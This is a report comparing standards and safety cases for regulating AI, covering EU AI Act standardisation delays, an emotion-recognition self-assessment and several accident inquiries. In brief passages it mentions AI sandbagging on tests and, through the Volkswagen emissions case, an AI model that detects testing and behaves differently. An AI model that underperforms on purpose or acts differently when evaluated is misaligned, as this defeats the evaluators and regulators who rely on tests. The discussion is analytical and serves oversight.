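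They assessed it with a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue is a long questionnaire covering six areas: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. It resembles a standard because everyone gets the same questions, and a safety case because developers have to collect evidence and argue that their own system meets the criteria. The team covered only reliability and fairness, partly because they lacked time.

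| Measure | Rebuilt original model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in recognising four emotions | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Average confidence in its answers | About 27% | 78.7% |
| Trainable parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) | About 1,700 | More than 300,000 |
| Accuracy by sex, race and age | No data for a comparison | Measured |

The most useful discovery was that the original model had low confidence. Its accuracy of 54% looked passable in the documentation, since guessing among four emotions would give about 25%. But its average confidence was barely above 25%, so it scored the emotion it chose only slightly higher than the other three. The team had to test the model to find this, so an assessor who read only the accuracy figures would have missed it.

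The improvement in accuracy is harder to interpret. The team added a third set of images and changed the mix of emotions, so the two accuracy figures come from different data. The new model also has more than 170 times as many parameters and uses a different training method. The catalogue may have prompted these changes, but a competent developer might have made many of them anyway, and nobody built a system without the catalogue for comparison.

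Higher confidence is not always better, though the team treated it as an improvement in itself. A reliable model should be right about 79% of the time when it is 79% confident. If the reported figure covers all its answers, the improved model is overconfident by about ten percentage points. This is still progress, because the original was underconfident by a wider margin.

The fairness results show how much discretion a self-assessor has. Accuracy was nearly 70% for white faces and 62% for African-American faces, a gap the team considered acceptable. Accuracy was above 68% for people under 70 but only 46% for older people. The team could not find more training images of older people, who were not the installation's main audience, and left the problem unsolved. It still concluded that the system met the fairness criteria, but noted that other uses would require a solution.

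That may be a reasonable decision for an art installation, but an outside assessor could have reached a different one from the same numbers. The numbers are also uncertain, because the original images had no information about race or age and the team used other software to estimate it. If that software makes more mistakes with some groups, the fairness figures will be wrong too.

The exercise could not establish that the system complied with the AI Act. Autischer and colleagues point out that the catalogue is not a harmonised standard and completing it is not a conformity assessment. Emotion recognition is also a biometric use, so without harmonised standards a company selling such a system would have needed a notified body to assess it, however well the company completed the questionnaire.

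### Whether either approach works

Habli and colleagues support safety cases and have helped develop the methods, but they conclude that "the evidence base for the value of safety cases is poor". They describe published accounts of successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. The projects and their reporting vary so much that researchers can hardly compare them.

They do not conclude that safety cases are useless. Most safety activities lack good evidence that they work, because accidents are rare and companies do not share their data. But they argue that an ineffective safety case can do harm. It takes money and engineers' time, probably from other safety work, so a safety case that teaches the developer nothing can leave the system less safe. The practical question is whether safety cases are better than the alternatives, and for which systems.

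The evidence for standards, the obvious alternative to safety cases, is no better. After a 2014 workshop on the subject, Graydon and Holloway wrote that too little was known to say whether any software safety standard worked in the most important sense, limiting doubt about whether a system is safe. People also did not agree on what "work" should mean. A standard might also prevent particular mistakes, make developers more competent, or give certifiers a reason to demand changes.

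The same standard can succeed under one of these meanings and fail under another. Developers could learn nothing from a vague standard, but a good assessor could still use it to refuse approval until a developer fixes a dangerous design. This would be of limited help in recruitment and other areas where companies assess themselves under the AI Act.

Supporters of software standards usually point to aviation's safety record. Graydon and Holloway find this unconvincing because careful companies may both follow standards well and build safe aircraft. Several workshop participants thought that the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software without their standards. Even if DO-178C improved safety in the past, it might work less well for more complex or autonomous systems.

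Standards are easier for researchers to study than safety cases, which vary more and are often confidential. Many companies follow the same standard, so researchers should be able to compare faults in products built to different standards. But the companies control the records of faults, and fear that releasing them could help competitors or lead to lawsuits.

Habli and colleagues sketch a study that would compare the approaches more fairly. Some developers of aircraft software would write a structured safety case, others would keep a detailed list of hazards and controls, and others would produce the documents that DO-178C requires. Researchers would first check how well each group understood the ways its software could contribute to accidents, then count safety incidents over five years of operation. Habli and colleagues admit that the study would be expensive and that industry might not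 pay for it. They therefore recommend starting with close observation of single projects, which costs less and could show whether writing a safety case ever leads engineers to change a design.

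## How far standards lag behind AI capability

Researchers know little about whether standards make software safer, but they can measure how long standards take to develop, because each stage has a recorded date. The main dates for the AI Act's high-risk standards are as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards, due in April 2025 |
| 12 July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act |
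| September 2024 | CEN and CENELEC report significant delays |
| April 2025 | They miss the first deadline |
| 23 June 2025 | The Commission renews the request, due on 31 August 2025 |
| 31 August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the second deadline |
| 14–16 October 2025 | They agree on measures to speed up the work |
| 12 July 2026 | They adopt EN 18286, on quality management |
| 24 July 2026 | The EU publishes a law postponing the high-risk rules |
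| 14 October 2026 | The Commission's citation of EN 18286 takes effect, the first under the Act |
| 28 February 2027 | The Commission's request expires |
| 2 December 2027 | The rules start to apply to uses such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | The rules start to apply to AI in regulated products |

The first citation came 41 months after the first request. On 21 October 2026, the European Parliament's research service still listed all the other standards as under development.

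The second deadline was never realistic. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) gave CEN and CENELEC ten weeks to finish work that, nine months earlier, they had reported was badly delayed. The date also caused confusion, and a presentation to national governments that September, the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), gave the new deadline as August 2026. It also correctly forecast the first standards for the second half of 2026.

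EN 18286 took about a year to go from public enquiry to citation. The draft on risk management reached public enquiry in May 2026. The logging part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) was still a draft in July, as was CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), which contains specifications for AI systems. If these three move at the same pace, the Commission will cite them around the middle of 2027, and companies will have about half a year to adopt them before the first duties begin. A draft that enters public enquiry in 2027 would probably be cited after that. The Commission may also have to renew its request again.

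### Why the standards were late

The first timetable was much shorter than usual for standards bodies. In its slides *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request*, CEN-CENELEC's drafting committee asked how it could build solid standards in two years instead of three to five. EN 18286 took a little over three years from request to adoption, which is fairly quick compared with the usual three to five.

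The committee is also unusually large, with hundreds of experts from 35 countries, according to Adam Leon Smith in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*. He says nobody in the standards community had seen a bigger or more inclusive one. The committee had to reach consensus even though, according to the presentation to governments, many of its experts had never drafted a standard before.

The committee also worked without a finished law for more than half of the original timetable. It started from the Commission's proposal, and the final AI Act appeared almost 14 months later. The renewed request was partly meant to align the requirements with the final text.

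The hardest problem is measurement. A standard test should give independent laboratories similar results. But Bisconti and Galisai explain that an AI model can give different outputs for the same input, and that a small change in the test data can cause a large drop in performance. A laboratory can make results repeatable by fixing the software versions and the source of randomness, but the test conditions may then no longer resemble real use. So the committee first has to decide how much variation is acceptable and how to measure it.

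Smith points out that the Commission wanted standards in areas with no existing state of the art. Its request defines the state of the art as accepted good practice based on consolidated findings of science, technology and experience, so in those areas a committee has no such practice to write down yet.

These explanations come largely from people involved in standards work, who have an interest in stressing how difficult it is. The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 law on the security of products such as routers and smart locks, provides a partial check on them. According to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, the Commission requested standards in February 2025 and the first appeared 21 months later, on 18 November 2026. The first AI standard took 38 months to reach the same stage.

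Cybersecurity is an older field with more established methods, which may explain some of the difference. But the Cyber Resilience Act was already law when the Commission made its request. The first standard came almost exactly two years after the law was published in both cases. Two cases don't prove much, but they suggest that the Commission gained little by starting the AI work before the law was final.

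In both cases, the first standard was general, and more specific ones have to follow. Over 30 standards are in preparation for the Cyber Resilience Act. Publishing a standard does not by itself create a presumption of conformity.

Standards for slower-moving subjects have also been late. Smith mentions a revision of the European cement standard that had been under way for more than a decade. Makers of radio equipment had no harmonised standards for some of their cybersecurity duties until 2025, and nearly all of them had to plan for an expensive assessment by a notified body. Delays are therefore normal in this system, but they matter more for AI because the products change so much in the meantime.

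### The October 2025 shortcut

CEN and CENELEC responded to the missed deadlines with a package of measures they called exceptional and temporary. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two main changes. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, which would then go to the working groups for final comments. A draft that did well in the public enquiry would skip the formal vote. They aimed to have the standards by the end of 2026.

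The package came during a period of conflict inside the committee. Smith describes heated debates about working methods, participation rules and governance, and thinks they reflect a tension between meeting the Act's original start date and producing sound standards with broad support.

There are two objections to the shortcut. A small drafting group favours people whose employers can spare them, in a committee that critics already considered too close to large companies. And when a draft skips the vote, the committee doesn't deal with comments from the enquiry until the next version of the standard, which seems to me the more serious problem in principle.

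Suppose a women's organisation points out during the enquiry that a draft standard on bias doesn't require comparing mothers with other women. The first edition could still come out without that test, and if the Commission cited it, companies that followed it would have the presumption of conformity until a second edition came out.

CEN-CENELEC respond that the enquiry stays open to everyone and that work on the next version will begin immediately after publication. The Commission can also still refuse to cite a text, which is a safeguard, but a refusal would use up the time the shortcut saved. EN 18286 apparently followed the normal procedure, since the iTeh Standards catalogue lists a formal vote that closed on 11 June 2026.

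### What the delay did to the law

The high-risk rules were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by 16 months for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and by a year for AI in regulated products. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original start date. (The Parliament's own briefing dates the adoption to 29 May, which does not match the Official Journal.)

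The law's recitals, which set out the reasons for it, cite both late standards and member states' delays in setting up national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment.

The Commission had first proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, as ETUC reported in December 2025. Under that plan, a slow standards committee could have delayed the rules. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will begin whether or not the standards are ready, unless lawmakers intervene again.

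The postponement will also have an effect after it ends, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. The company with the job-sorting software therefore has 16 more months to put a product on sale under the old conditions. Most AI products change often, so many exemptions may not last long. But the rule gives a company a reason to put off a major redesign, even one that would make its product fairer.

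Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and calls the changes more cosmetic than real. She thinks the EU has only gained time. This is largely true for a recruitment company, which will have to prove much the same things in December 2027 as it would have in August 2026.

### Measuring the lag against capability

Forty-one months is a long time in AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months more recently.

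If the horizon doubles every *d* months, a lag of *L* months contains *L* ÷ *d* doublings, so the horizon grows by a factor of:

2^(*L* ÷ *d*)

Over a lag of 41 months, the length of tasks the best model can manage grows by a factor of about 58 (2^5.9) if it doubles every seven months, or about 1,200 (2^10.25) if it doubles every four. If the best model could manage five-minute tasks when the Commission made its request, the best model at the first citation would manage tasks of about five hours on the slower trend and 100 hours on the faster one.

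The two answers differ by a factor of 21, although the doubling times differ by less than a factor of two. Anyone who quotes either answer should therefore say which trend it is based on.

The 41 months also overstate how old the standard is, because the committee could keep revising the text as it worked. The time between the text's adoption and the day a company has to rely on it matters more to the company.

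| Interval | Length | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request to first citation | 41 months | 58-fold | 1,200-fold |
| Adoption of EN 18286 to the first high-risk duties | 17 months | 5-fold | 19-fold |

Even the smaller figures are large, but they don't mean the standard is 5 or 19 times out of date. METR's tasks are mostly software work with clear instructions and a clear result. Completing half of them is far below the reliability anyone would want from a medical device. The horizon also doesn't measure bias or how much harm a failure would cause.

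Many high-risk systems are not frontier models. Progress at the frontier hardly matters for a product such as a program that scores loan applications with a few dozen variables, which may work in 2027 exactly as it did in 2023.

The lag matters when new abilities change what a product does. The job-sorting software might begin as a program that ranks CVs. Its maker could later build it on a more capable model that searches the web for each applicant, writes to former employers and arranges interviews. A test of ranking accuracy would not cover these new tasks. Lawmakers have also had trouble keeping up. The 2026 regulation's list of technologies for notified bodies places "Agentic AI" under other emerging technologies that the remaining codes do not cover.

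### Which standards age fastest

Process standards age more slowly than test methods, so some critics go too far when they conclude that AI standards are bound to be obsolete on arrival. EN 18286 requires a company to have procedures for testing its system and to make someone responsible for them, which was good advice in 2023 and still will be in 2028. A fixed set of test questions can lose its value within months, once models solve all of them or developers train on them.

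Of the ten items the Commission requested, quality management, risk management and conformity assessment are mostly about process, while accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity depend much more on tests and on knowledge of current attacks. Data quality, logging, human oversight and information for users are in between. For example, a rule that a system must keep a record of its decisions should last, but the list of what to record will need to grow if the system starts using other software.

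The first standard the Commission cited was one of the most durable, probably because a committee can agree on a management procedure without first settling how to measure robustness. The standards companies most need for judging the product itself therefore come later, and those with thresholds may come later still. Under the European Parliament and Council's 2026 regulation, the Commission should request further standards that combine the AI Act with the rules for particular products. These are supposed to build on the general AI standards already cited, but most of the general standards do not exist yet.

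A committee can also write test standards that go out of date more slowly. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that a standard could require companies to test against a library of realistic threats and update it periodically. It could count a result as reproducible if the measured properties stay stable under controlled changes, without requiring the model to repeat its exact words. It could also specify which changes to a model require a new assessment.

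If companies refresh the tests themselves, however, each has to justify its choice much as it would in a safety case.

The lag is a serious problem for high-risk systems, but it does not make standards useless for them. The problem is worse for general-purpose models, because the Commission had not requested any standards for them by October 2026. If it made a request in December 2026 and the first standard took as long as the first under the Cyber Resilience Act or the AI Act, that standard would appear between September 2028 and February 2030. By then the models would probably be very different from those the committee had in mind when it started.

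### Safety cases on the same clock

A developer can write a safety case for each model without waiting for a standards committee. But somebody outside the company has to review the case, and developers now release models quickly. Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, or about one every 12 days, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

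A serious review of the cyberattack case described earlier would take much longer than that. Reviewers would need to examine the list of attack scenarios, check how volunteers performed without the model, and try to get higher scores out of the model than the developer did. To repeat the experiment, they would have to recruit new volunteers.

The EU's timetables give some idea of how fast a regulator works. The Commission took three months to cite EN 18286 after it was adopted, even though Commission officials had followed the drafting. Under the 2026 regulation, when a national authority asks the AI Office to act on an AI system that the Office supervises, the Office has up to four months to reply whether it intends to act. A thorough review of a safety case is unlikely to be much quicker than either of these tasks.

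Suppose, then, that an outside review takes three months, or 13 weeks. At one model every 1.75 weeks, the number of reviews under way at any time would be:

13 ÷ 1.75 ≈ 7.4

A regulator would need seven or eight teams for this one developer. With only one team, it could review about one model in seven, and the developer would have to hold back the others or release them unreviewed.

Few developers keep up such a pace all year, and models released so close together probably share much of their training and many of their safeguards. Reviewers could examine the shared part of the argument once and then look only at what had changed. This would save a lot of work, but the developer would have to support the claim that the changes are minor for each model. Giving a model a new tool, or letting it work unsupervised for longer, can matter more than releasing it under a new name.

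Safety cases have one advantage over standards here, which is that each covers a particular model, whereas a standard applies to products that did not exist when the committee wrote it. A safety case needs an update only when the model, its use or the known attacks change, so it does not become wrong when a rival releases a better model.

A developer that wants to reuse an argument for later models loses much of this advantage, particularly if the argument is that the model lacks a dangerous skill. If that skill grew as fast as METR's time horizon, an argument covering every model released over the next year would need a margin of about 3.3-fold (2^(12 ÷ 7)) if the horizon doubled every seven months, or 8-fold if it doubled every four. If a model were already halfway to the dangerous level, later models would reach it in four to seven months. An inability argument therefore needs an expiry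 date. Hacking skill may not follow METR's trend, so a developer should measure it directly.

Templates speed up writing and reviewing, but they too bring back part of the delay because someone has to keep their assumptions up to date. These include the cyberattack template's 2024 assumption about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

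## What accident inquiries found

People who approve a system can accept a wrong assumption whether they use a standard or a safety case. When the system later fails, an official inquiry may have the time and legal powers to find out how this happened. Four well-documented failures allow a comparison of the two approaches. The Boeing 737 MAX and Volkswagen's diesel cars had to satisfy rules and tests that applied to every maker. The Nimrod, a British military aircraft, and the signalling on a Welsh railway line each had a safety case.

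### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157 (Lincoln Daily News, *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes*), and regulators grounded the model. In both crashes, a false sensor reading had triggered MCAS, software that pushes the nose down when the aircraft seems to be pitching up too steeply.

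Boeing's MCAS software met its requirements. When a false sensor reading showed the nose dangerously high, MCAS pushed the nose down, as Boeing had designed it to do, and it did so again after the pilots pulled the nose back up. The mistakes were in the requirements, which let a single sensor trigger the system, and in the hazard classification, which underrated the danger of a false activation.

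According to the House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020), the original version of MCAS activated only in steep turns at high speed. Boeing later extended it to lower speeds and let it move the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees. This account of the change comes from the conclusions of the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigator, as quoted by the aviation news site AirInsight.

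Boeing's hazard analysis rated an unintended movement of this kind as "Major" in normal flight, which is less serious than "Hazardous" or "Catastrophic". Because of this rating, Boeing did not have to analyse the failure more rigorously. It also did not use a flight simulator to test the full 2.5 degrees of movement at low speed, or repeated false activations, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

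The rating depended partly on how fast pilots would react. Boeing assumed that they would respond within three seconds, as guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed. The Lion Air pilots took longer. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) reports that they did not understand what the aircraft was doing, and that neither their manuals nor their training had mentioned MCAS. A standard can spread an error like the three-second assumption, since any manufacturer could rely on the same guidance.

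The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX on 8 March 2017 by amending an existing certificate. It treated the plane as the 12th derivative of a model it had already approved, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Boeing employees carried out some of the certification tasks for the FAA. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) says the committee's final report lists this conflict of interest among the five main causes. The other four it lists are production pressure, faulty design assumptions, Boeing's influence over its regulator and a "culture of concealment". Boeing had withheld important information about MCAS from the FAA and from pilots.

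The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote that report, so it is less neutral than an accident investigation. But the Indonesian investigators also criticised the reliance on one sensor and the assumptions about pilots. They found other causes too: a Florida company had supplied a faulty second-hand sensor, Lion Air had failed to ground the aircraft after similar trouble on its previous flight, and the crew had made mistakes. Better maintenance might have saved that flight, but an aircraft that relies on one sensor will eventually fly with a faulty one.

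The crashes, which killed 346 people, illustrate the gap that Holloway and Graydon described in DO-178C, which relies on a separate process to get the requirements right. They are consistent with Rushby's 2015 observation that no serious aircraft incident had come from faulty software itself, but they make that observation much less reassuring.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised the official emissions test. In the test, the car runs on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a published sequence of speeds. The software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. If these matched the test, the car ran its emissions controls in full. On the road it used a different setting and emitted up to 40 times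 the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

The agency had certified these cars for model years 2009 to 2015, about 482,000 of them in the United States. It relied on laboratory results and on the manufacturer's application, which had to list and justify any device that made the emissions controls less effective in normal driving. Volkswagen left its software off the list. The approval failed because the test was so predictable that a car's software could detect it, and because the regulator depended on the company to disclose anything the test could not reveal.

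Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting portable measuring equipment into cars and driving them on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and another 5 to 20 times. For more than a year, the company blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. It also recalled cars for a supposed repair, but California's regulator tested them again and found little improvement. Volkswagen admitted the deception only after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 models without an explanation.

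This is an extreme case of a company optimising for a known test. Tuning an engine to do well in the laboratory may still improve it a little on the road, but Volkswagen gave its cars a separate way of running for the test. Repeating the test would not have revealed this, because Volkswagen had designed the software to recognise the test every time. An AI model that can detect when it is being tested raises the same problem, even if nobody programmed it to behave differently during tests.

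Regulators responded by making tests harder to predict. The US agency told manufacturers that it might test cars under any conditions that drivers could reasonably meet, and the EU added emissions tests on real roads from 2017.

### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a hot-air pipe in a bay of the lower fuselage. Software did not cause the accident, but the aircraft's safety case had failed in ways that could happen just as easily with a safety case for software or AI. It contained false claims about safeguards, and the people who accepted it did not check them.

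The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* says it is at least as likely as not that no part of the Nimrod failed. The pipe was meant to be hot, and the fuel had most likely overflowed through a valve that was supposed to release it, then run back along the outside of the fuselage and into the bay. The accident suggests that safety cases, like standards, can miss the accidents Leveson describes, in which working parts interact badly.

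Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry and wrote *The Nimrod Review* (2009), traced the danger to design changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. From September 2002, military regulations required a safety case for aircraft like the Nimrod. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the work and a Ministry of Defence team completed the third, with QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

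The Military Aviation Authority, the regulator that Britain set up after the inquiry, lists several of the mistakes in the safety case:

| What the safety case claimed | What was true |
|---|---|
| The bay had a system to detect and put out fires | It had neither |
| The hot-air pipe was in use only while the engines started | Crews used it routinely in flight |
| Insulation kept the pipe's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some parts of the pipework had none |
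| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

The leak figure shows how far the argument had departed from experience. If it applied to a whole aircraft, the fleet would have to fly 26 million hours a year to have one leak a fortnight, which would mean keeping nearly 3,000 aircraft in the air day and night. A mechanic could have spotted the error immediately. But Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that no one at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, was involved in writing the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

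The review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, says that BAE Systems had listed the fire danger from the pipe as Hazard H73 but left it "Open" and "Unclassified". When the company handed over the work, 40% of the hazards were still open and 30% were unclassified. It gave the impression that it had finished and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The ministry's team later rated H73 as "Tolerable", and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

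Haddon-Cave's explanation was that everyone assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. This is the confirmation bias that Leveson warns about. It was made worse because the aircraft was already in service when its safety case was written. A team in that position is under pressure to justify the aircraft, because finding it unsafe might ground the fleet.

Both sides of the debate about safety cases cite this accident. In testimony to US lawmakers about offshore drilling, Leveson used it as an example of a "paperwork culture", in which employees spend their time arguing that a system is safe instead of making it safe. Hawkins argues that safety cases are crucial when people use them well, citing Haddon-Cave's finding that a case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss of the aircraft.

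The inquiry supports part of each view. Hawkins has a good argument about XV230, because H73 was on the list and a competent engineer who followed it up would have found the missing fire protection. But the problem went beyond one careless team, because Haddon-Cave found a dozen common shortcomings in military safety cases, including excessive length, routine outsourcing and audits that checked the process but not the substance. He noted that Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints about railway safety cases after the Ladbroke Grove train crash. Since safety cases often go wrong in ordinary use, advising people to apply the method properly is not enough.

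Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases "invaluable". He wanted the ministry to keep them but write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted them to be short and easy to understand, and proposed renaming them "risk cases" so that their writers would look for risks instead of assuming safety.

### The Cambrian railway line

On the Cambrian lines in Wales, a computer sends each train its permission to move and its speed limit by radio. Late on 19 October 2017, the computer restarted itself and lost seven temporary speed limits because it stored them in memory that a restart erased. A separate system called GEST should have resent them but did not. The next morning, four trains ran without the limits. One approached a level crossing at about 80 km/h, although the limit was 30 km/h to give people enough warning to cross. There was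 no accident. The first three drivers reported nothing, and the fourth noticed that the cab display was wrong.

*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), explains why the signallers had let the trains run. The signalling had to meet the strictest of four safety levels, which corresponds to about one dangerous failure in a billion hours. GEST met only the second-lowest level. Its supplier, Ansaldo STS, tried to make up for this by asking signallers to compare the limits on the GEST screen with a printed list after each restart.

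This check could work only if the screen showed what the radio computer held. But the same part of the GEST program both sent the limits to the radio computer and updated the screen. When it failed, probably because of a corrupted database, it did both jobs wrongly. The screen kept showing the limits from before the restart, marked with green flags, so even a careful signaller would have concluded that everything was in order.

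Railway standards should have prevented this. They required Ansaldo to analyse hazards, test the software against its safety requirements, and look for single failures that could defeat a safeguard. One requirement was that the screen always match the data in the radio computer, but no document specified that the screen needed its own route for receiving that data. Engineers in France wrote the software requirements and colleagues in Spain wrote the program, probably without knowing that separate routes mattered. The test for the screen requirement did not cover this kind of failure.

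The safety case had a different weakness. Ansaldo based its argument for GEST on an unfinished version it was developing for a French high-speed line, and analysed only the differences between the two. Before the French line's new signalling came into use, engineers changed its radio computer so that temporary speed limits survived a restart. They did this to spare track workers an awkward procedure, but it also removed the danger. Ansaldo could have made the same change in Wales but decided it was unnecessary because the signallers were checking the screen.

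Lloyd's Register Rail, the outside assessor that reviewed the safety case, came close to finding the problem. It asked for proof of an independent assessment of the French version and gave this request its most serious grade. Ansaldo replied that GEST had no safety case of its own because the French customer had not asked for one, and instead sent the customer's review of the whole French signalling system. The assessor accepted this and closed the query, so the panel that made the final decision had less reason to notice that the usual safety case was missing.

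That panel belonged to Network Rail, which owns the line and had to review the requirements as the customer. RAIB thinks it probably lacked the experience to do this rigorously. Network Rail had brought in experts but had not asked them to review GEST's requirements critically. A notified body also checked the signalling against European technical rules, but those rules did not cover GEST, so the notified body did not have to examine in detail how it worked.

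Years of operation had not exposed the fault either. By 2017 the radio computer was restarting itself 10 to 12 times a year, and it had done so more often before that, so it had probably restarted at least 65 times since the system opened in 2011. Even if GEST had worked every time, the rule of three would show only that its failure rate was below about 5% per restart.

RAIB concluded that a rigorous safety case for GEST as a product would probably have exposed the flaw. Hitachi STS, which took over Ansaldo, said that such a case would have been impossible because GEST ran on commercially available hardware and software. If that is true, it is a reason to doubt that GEST was suitable for the task, and it does not justify doing without the evidence. In a statement published by RAIB, Simon French, the Chief Inspector of Rail Accidents, described the general problem of engineers connecting "black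 boxes", some of them bought for another purpose, without fully understanding how each can fail. A company that builds recruitment software on another firm's AI model is in a similar position.

It took years to act on all five of RAIB's recommendations. The rail regulator, ORR (2020), reported that one had been implemented by December 2020. Stewart (2024), writing for the regulator, reported the last two as closed in March 2024, more than six years after the incident.

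### Where the errors lay

Inquiries examine failures, so they cannot show how often either approach fails. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many similar systems were approved under each approach and how many of those later caused harm. Four well-known failures are also not a random sample. Investigators already know what went wrong, so a warning that looks obvious in their report may have been one of hundreds when the approvers saw it.

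With those limits in mind, the errors can be sorted by where they occurred:

| Failure | Hazard identification | Evidence | Independence of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Boeing listed the hazard but rated it too low | No simulator tests of repeated activation; an untested assumption about pilots | Boeing employees did some of the regulator's work, and the company withheld information |
| Volkswagen | No error: everyone knew that the exhaust gases were harmful | Laboratory results did not represent driving on the road | Regulators were independent but relied on a test that the cars recognised |
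| Nimrod | The authors missed the route from the fuel valve to the bay and did not properly assess the hot pipe | False claims about fire protection, use of the pipe and leaks | The independent adviser signed off without reading the reports |
| Cambrian line | The analysis missed that one fault could disable both the upload and the check on it | No test of that fault; reliance on an unfinished French version | The assessor was independent but accepted a review of a different system |

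Bad evidence contributed to all four failures, and in each case someone had overstated its quality. Failure to identify hazards was a smaller problem than the theory suggests. Boeing and BAE Systems had each recorded the hazard that later killed people, but rated it too low or left it unresolved, so longer lists of hazards would not have helped much. Both companies needed someone with the authority to ask why a hazard had been given its rating and to delay approval until there was a good answer.

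Formal independence was not enough to provide this. QinetiQ and Lloyd's Register Rail were both separate from the company whose work they reviewed, but QinetiQ did not do its job, and Lloyd's Register Rail asked the right question but accepted a weak answer. The researchers in West Virginia had the advantage of collecting their own data, which neither reviewer did. A reviewer who only reads what the developer has written can find gaps and contradictions, but will struggle to find a false statement that fits the rest of the argument.

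### Whether the other approach would have caught them

The inquiries did not compare standards with safety cases in this way, so the following judgements are inferences from their findings.

A safety case might have caught the error in the 737 MAX, but probably not under the same arrangements for review. Boeing would have had to claim in writing that a false activation was manageable because pilots would respond within three seconds. A reviewer looking for reasons to doubt it would naturally have been able to ask what would happen if the pilots had never heard of MCAS, or if it activated again after they had corrected it. However, Boeing could have cited the FAA's own guidance, its employees would have done some of the reviewing, and it was already withholding information. A specific rule that no single sensor may trigger such a system would have been more reliable, and Boeing's redesigned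 MCAS does compare two sensors.

A safety case would probably not have stopped Volkswagen. The company concealed its software from regulators and then misled them for more than a year, so it could also have written a false safety case. A good reviewer might have questioned whether the laboratory results would hold on the road and asked for measurements from real journeys. But those measurements would have been worth little if Volkswagen had supplied them itself. The remedy was a better test, run by people who did not work for the company.

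A prescriptive rule could have caught the danger that the Nimrod safety case missed. If a rule had required fire detection and suppression wherever fuel could reach a hot pipe, an inspector could have opened the bay and seen that both were missing, without having to judge an argument. But the design flaws dated from long before safety cases became compulsory for military aircraft, and they had passed the approval process of the time. New rules also often exempt old designs. So a rule would probably have caught the danger only if it was specific, applied to aircraft already in service, and came with a physical inspection.

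Both approaches already applied to the Cambrian signalling. The standards required a search for single failures and set out the kind of product safety case that GEST lacked. Either the search or the safety case would probably have revealed the fault if the engineers had carried it out fully. More paperwork would have helped less than refusing to open the line until Ansaldo had answered the assessor's original question.

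## What recall and accident statistics show

Recall records, unlike accident inquiries, can show how often approved products fail, because researchers can compare the number recalled with the number on the market.

Medical devices have some of the most useful recall records, because many contain regulated software, makers test them against recognised standards, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes recalls, sorted into three classes. Class I, the most serious, is for products with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death.

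### Europe and the United States

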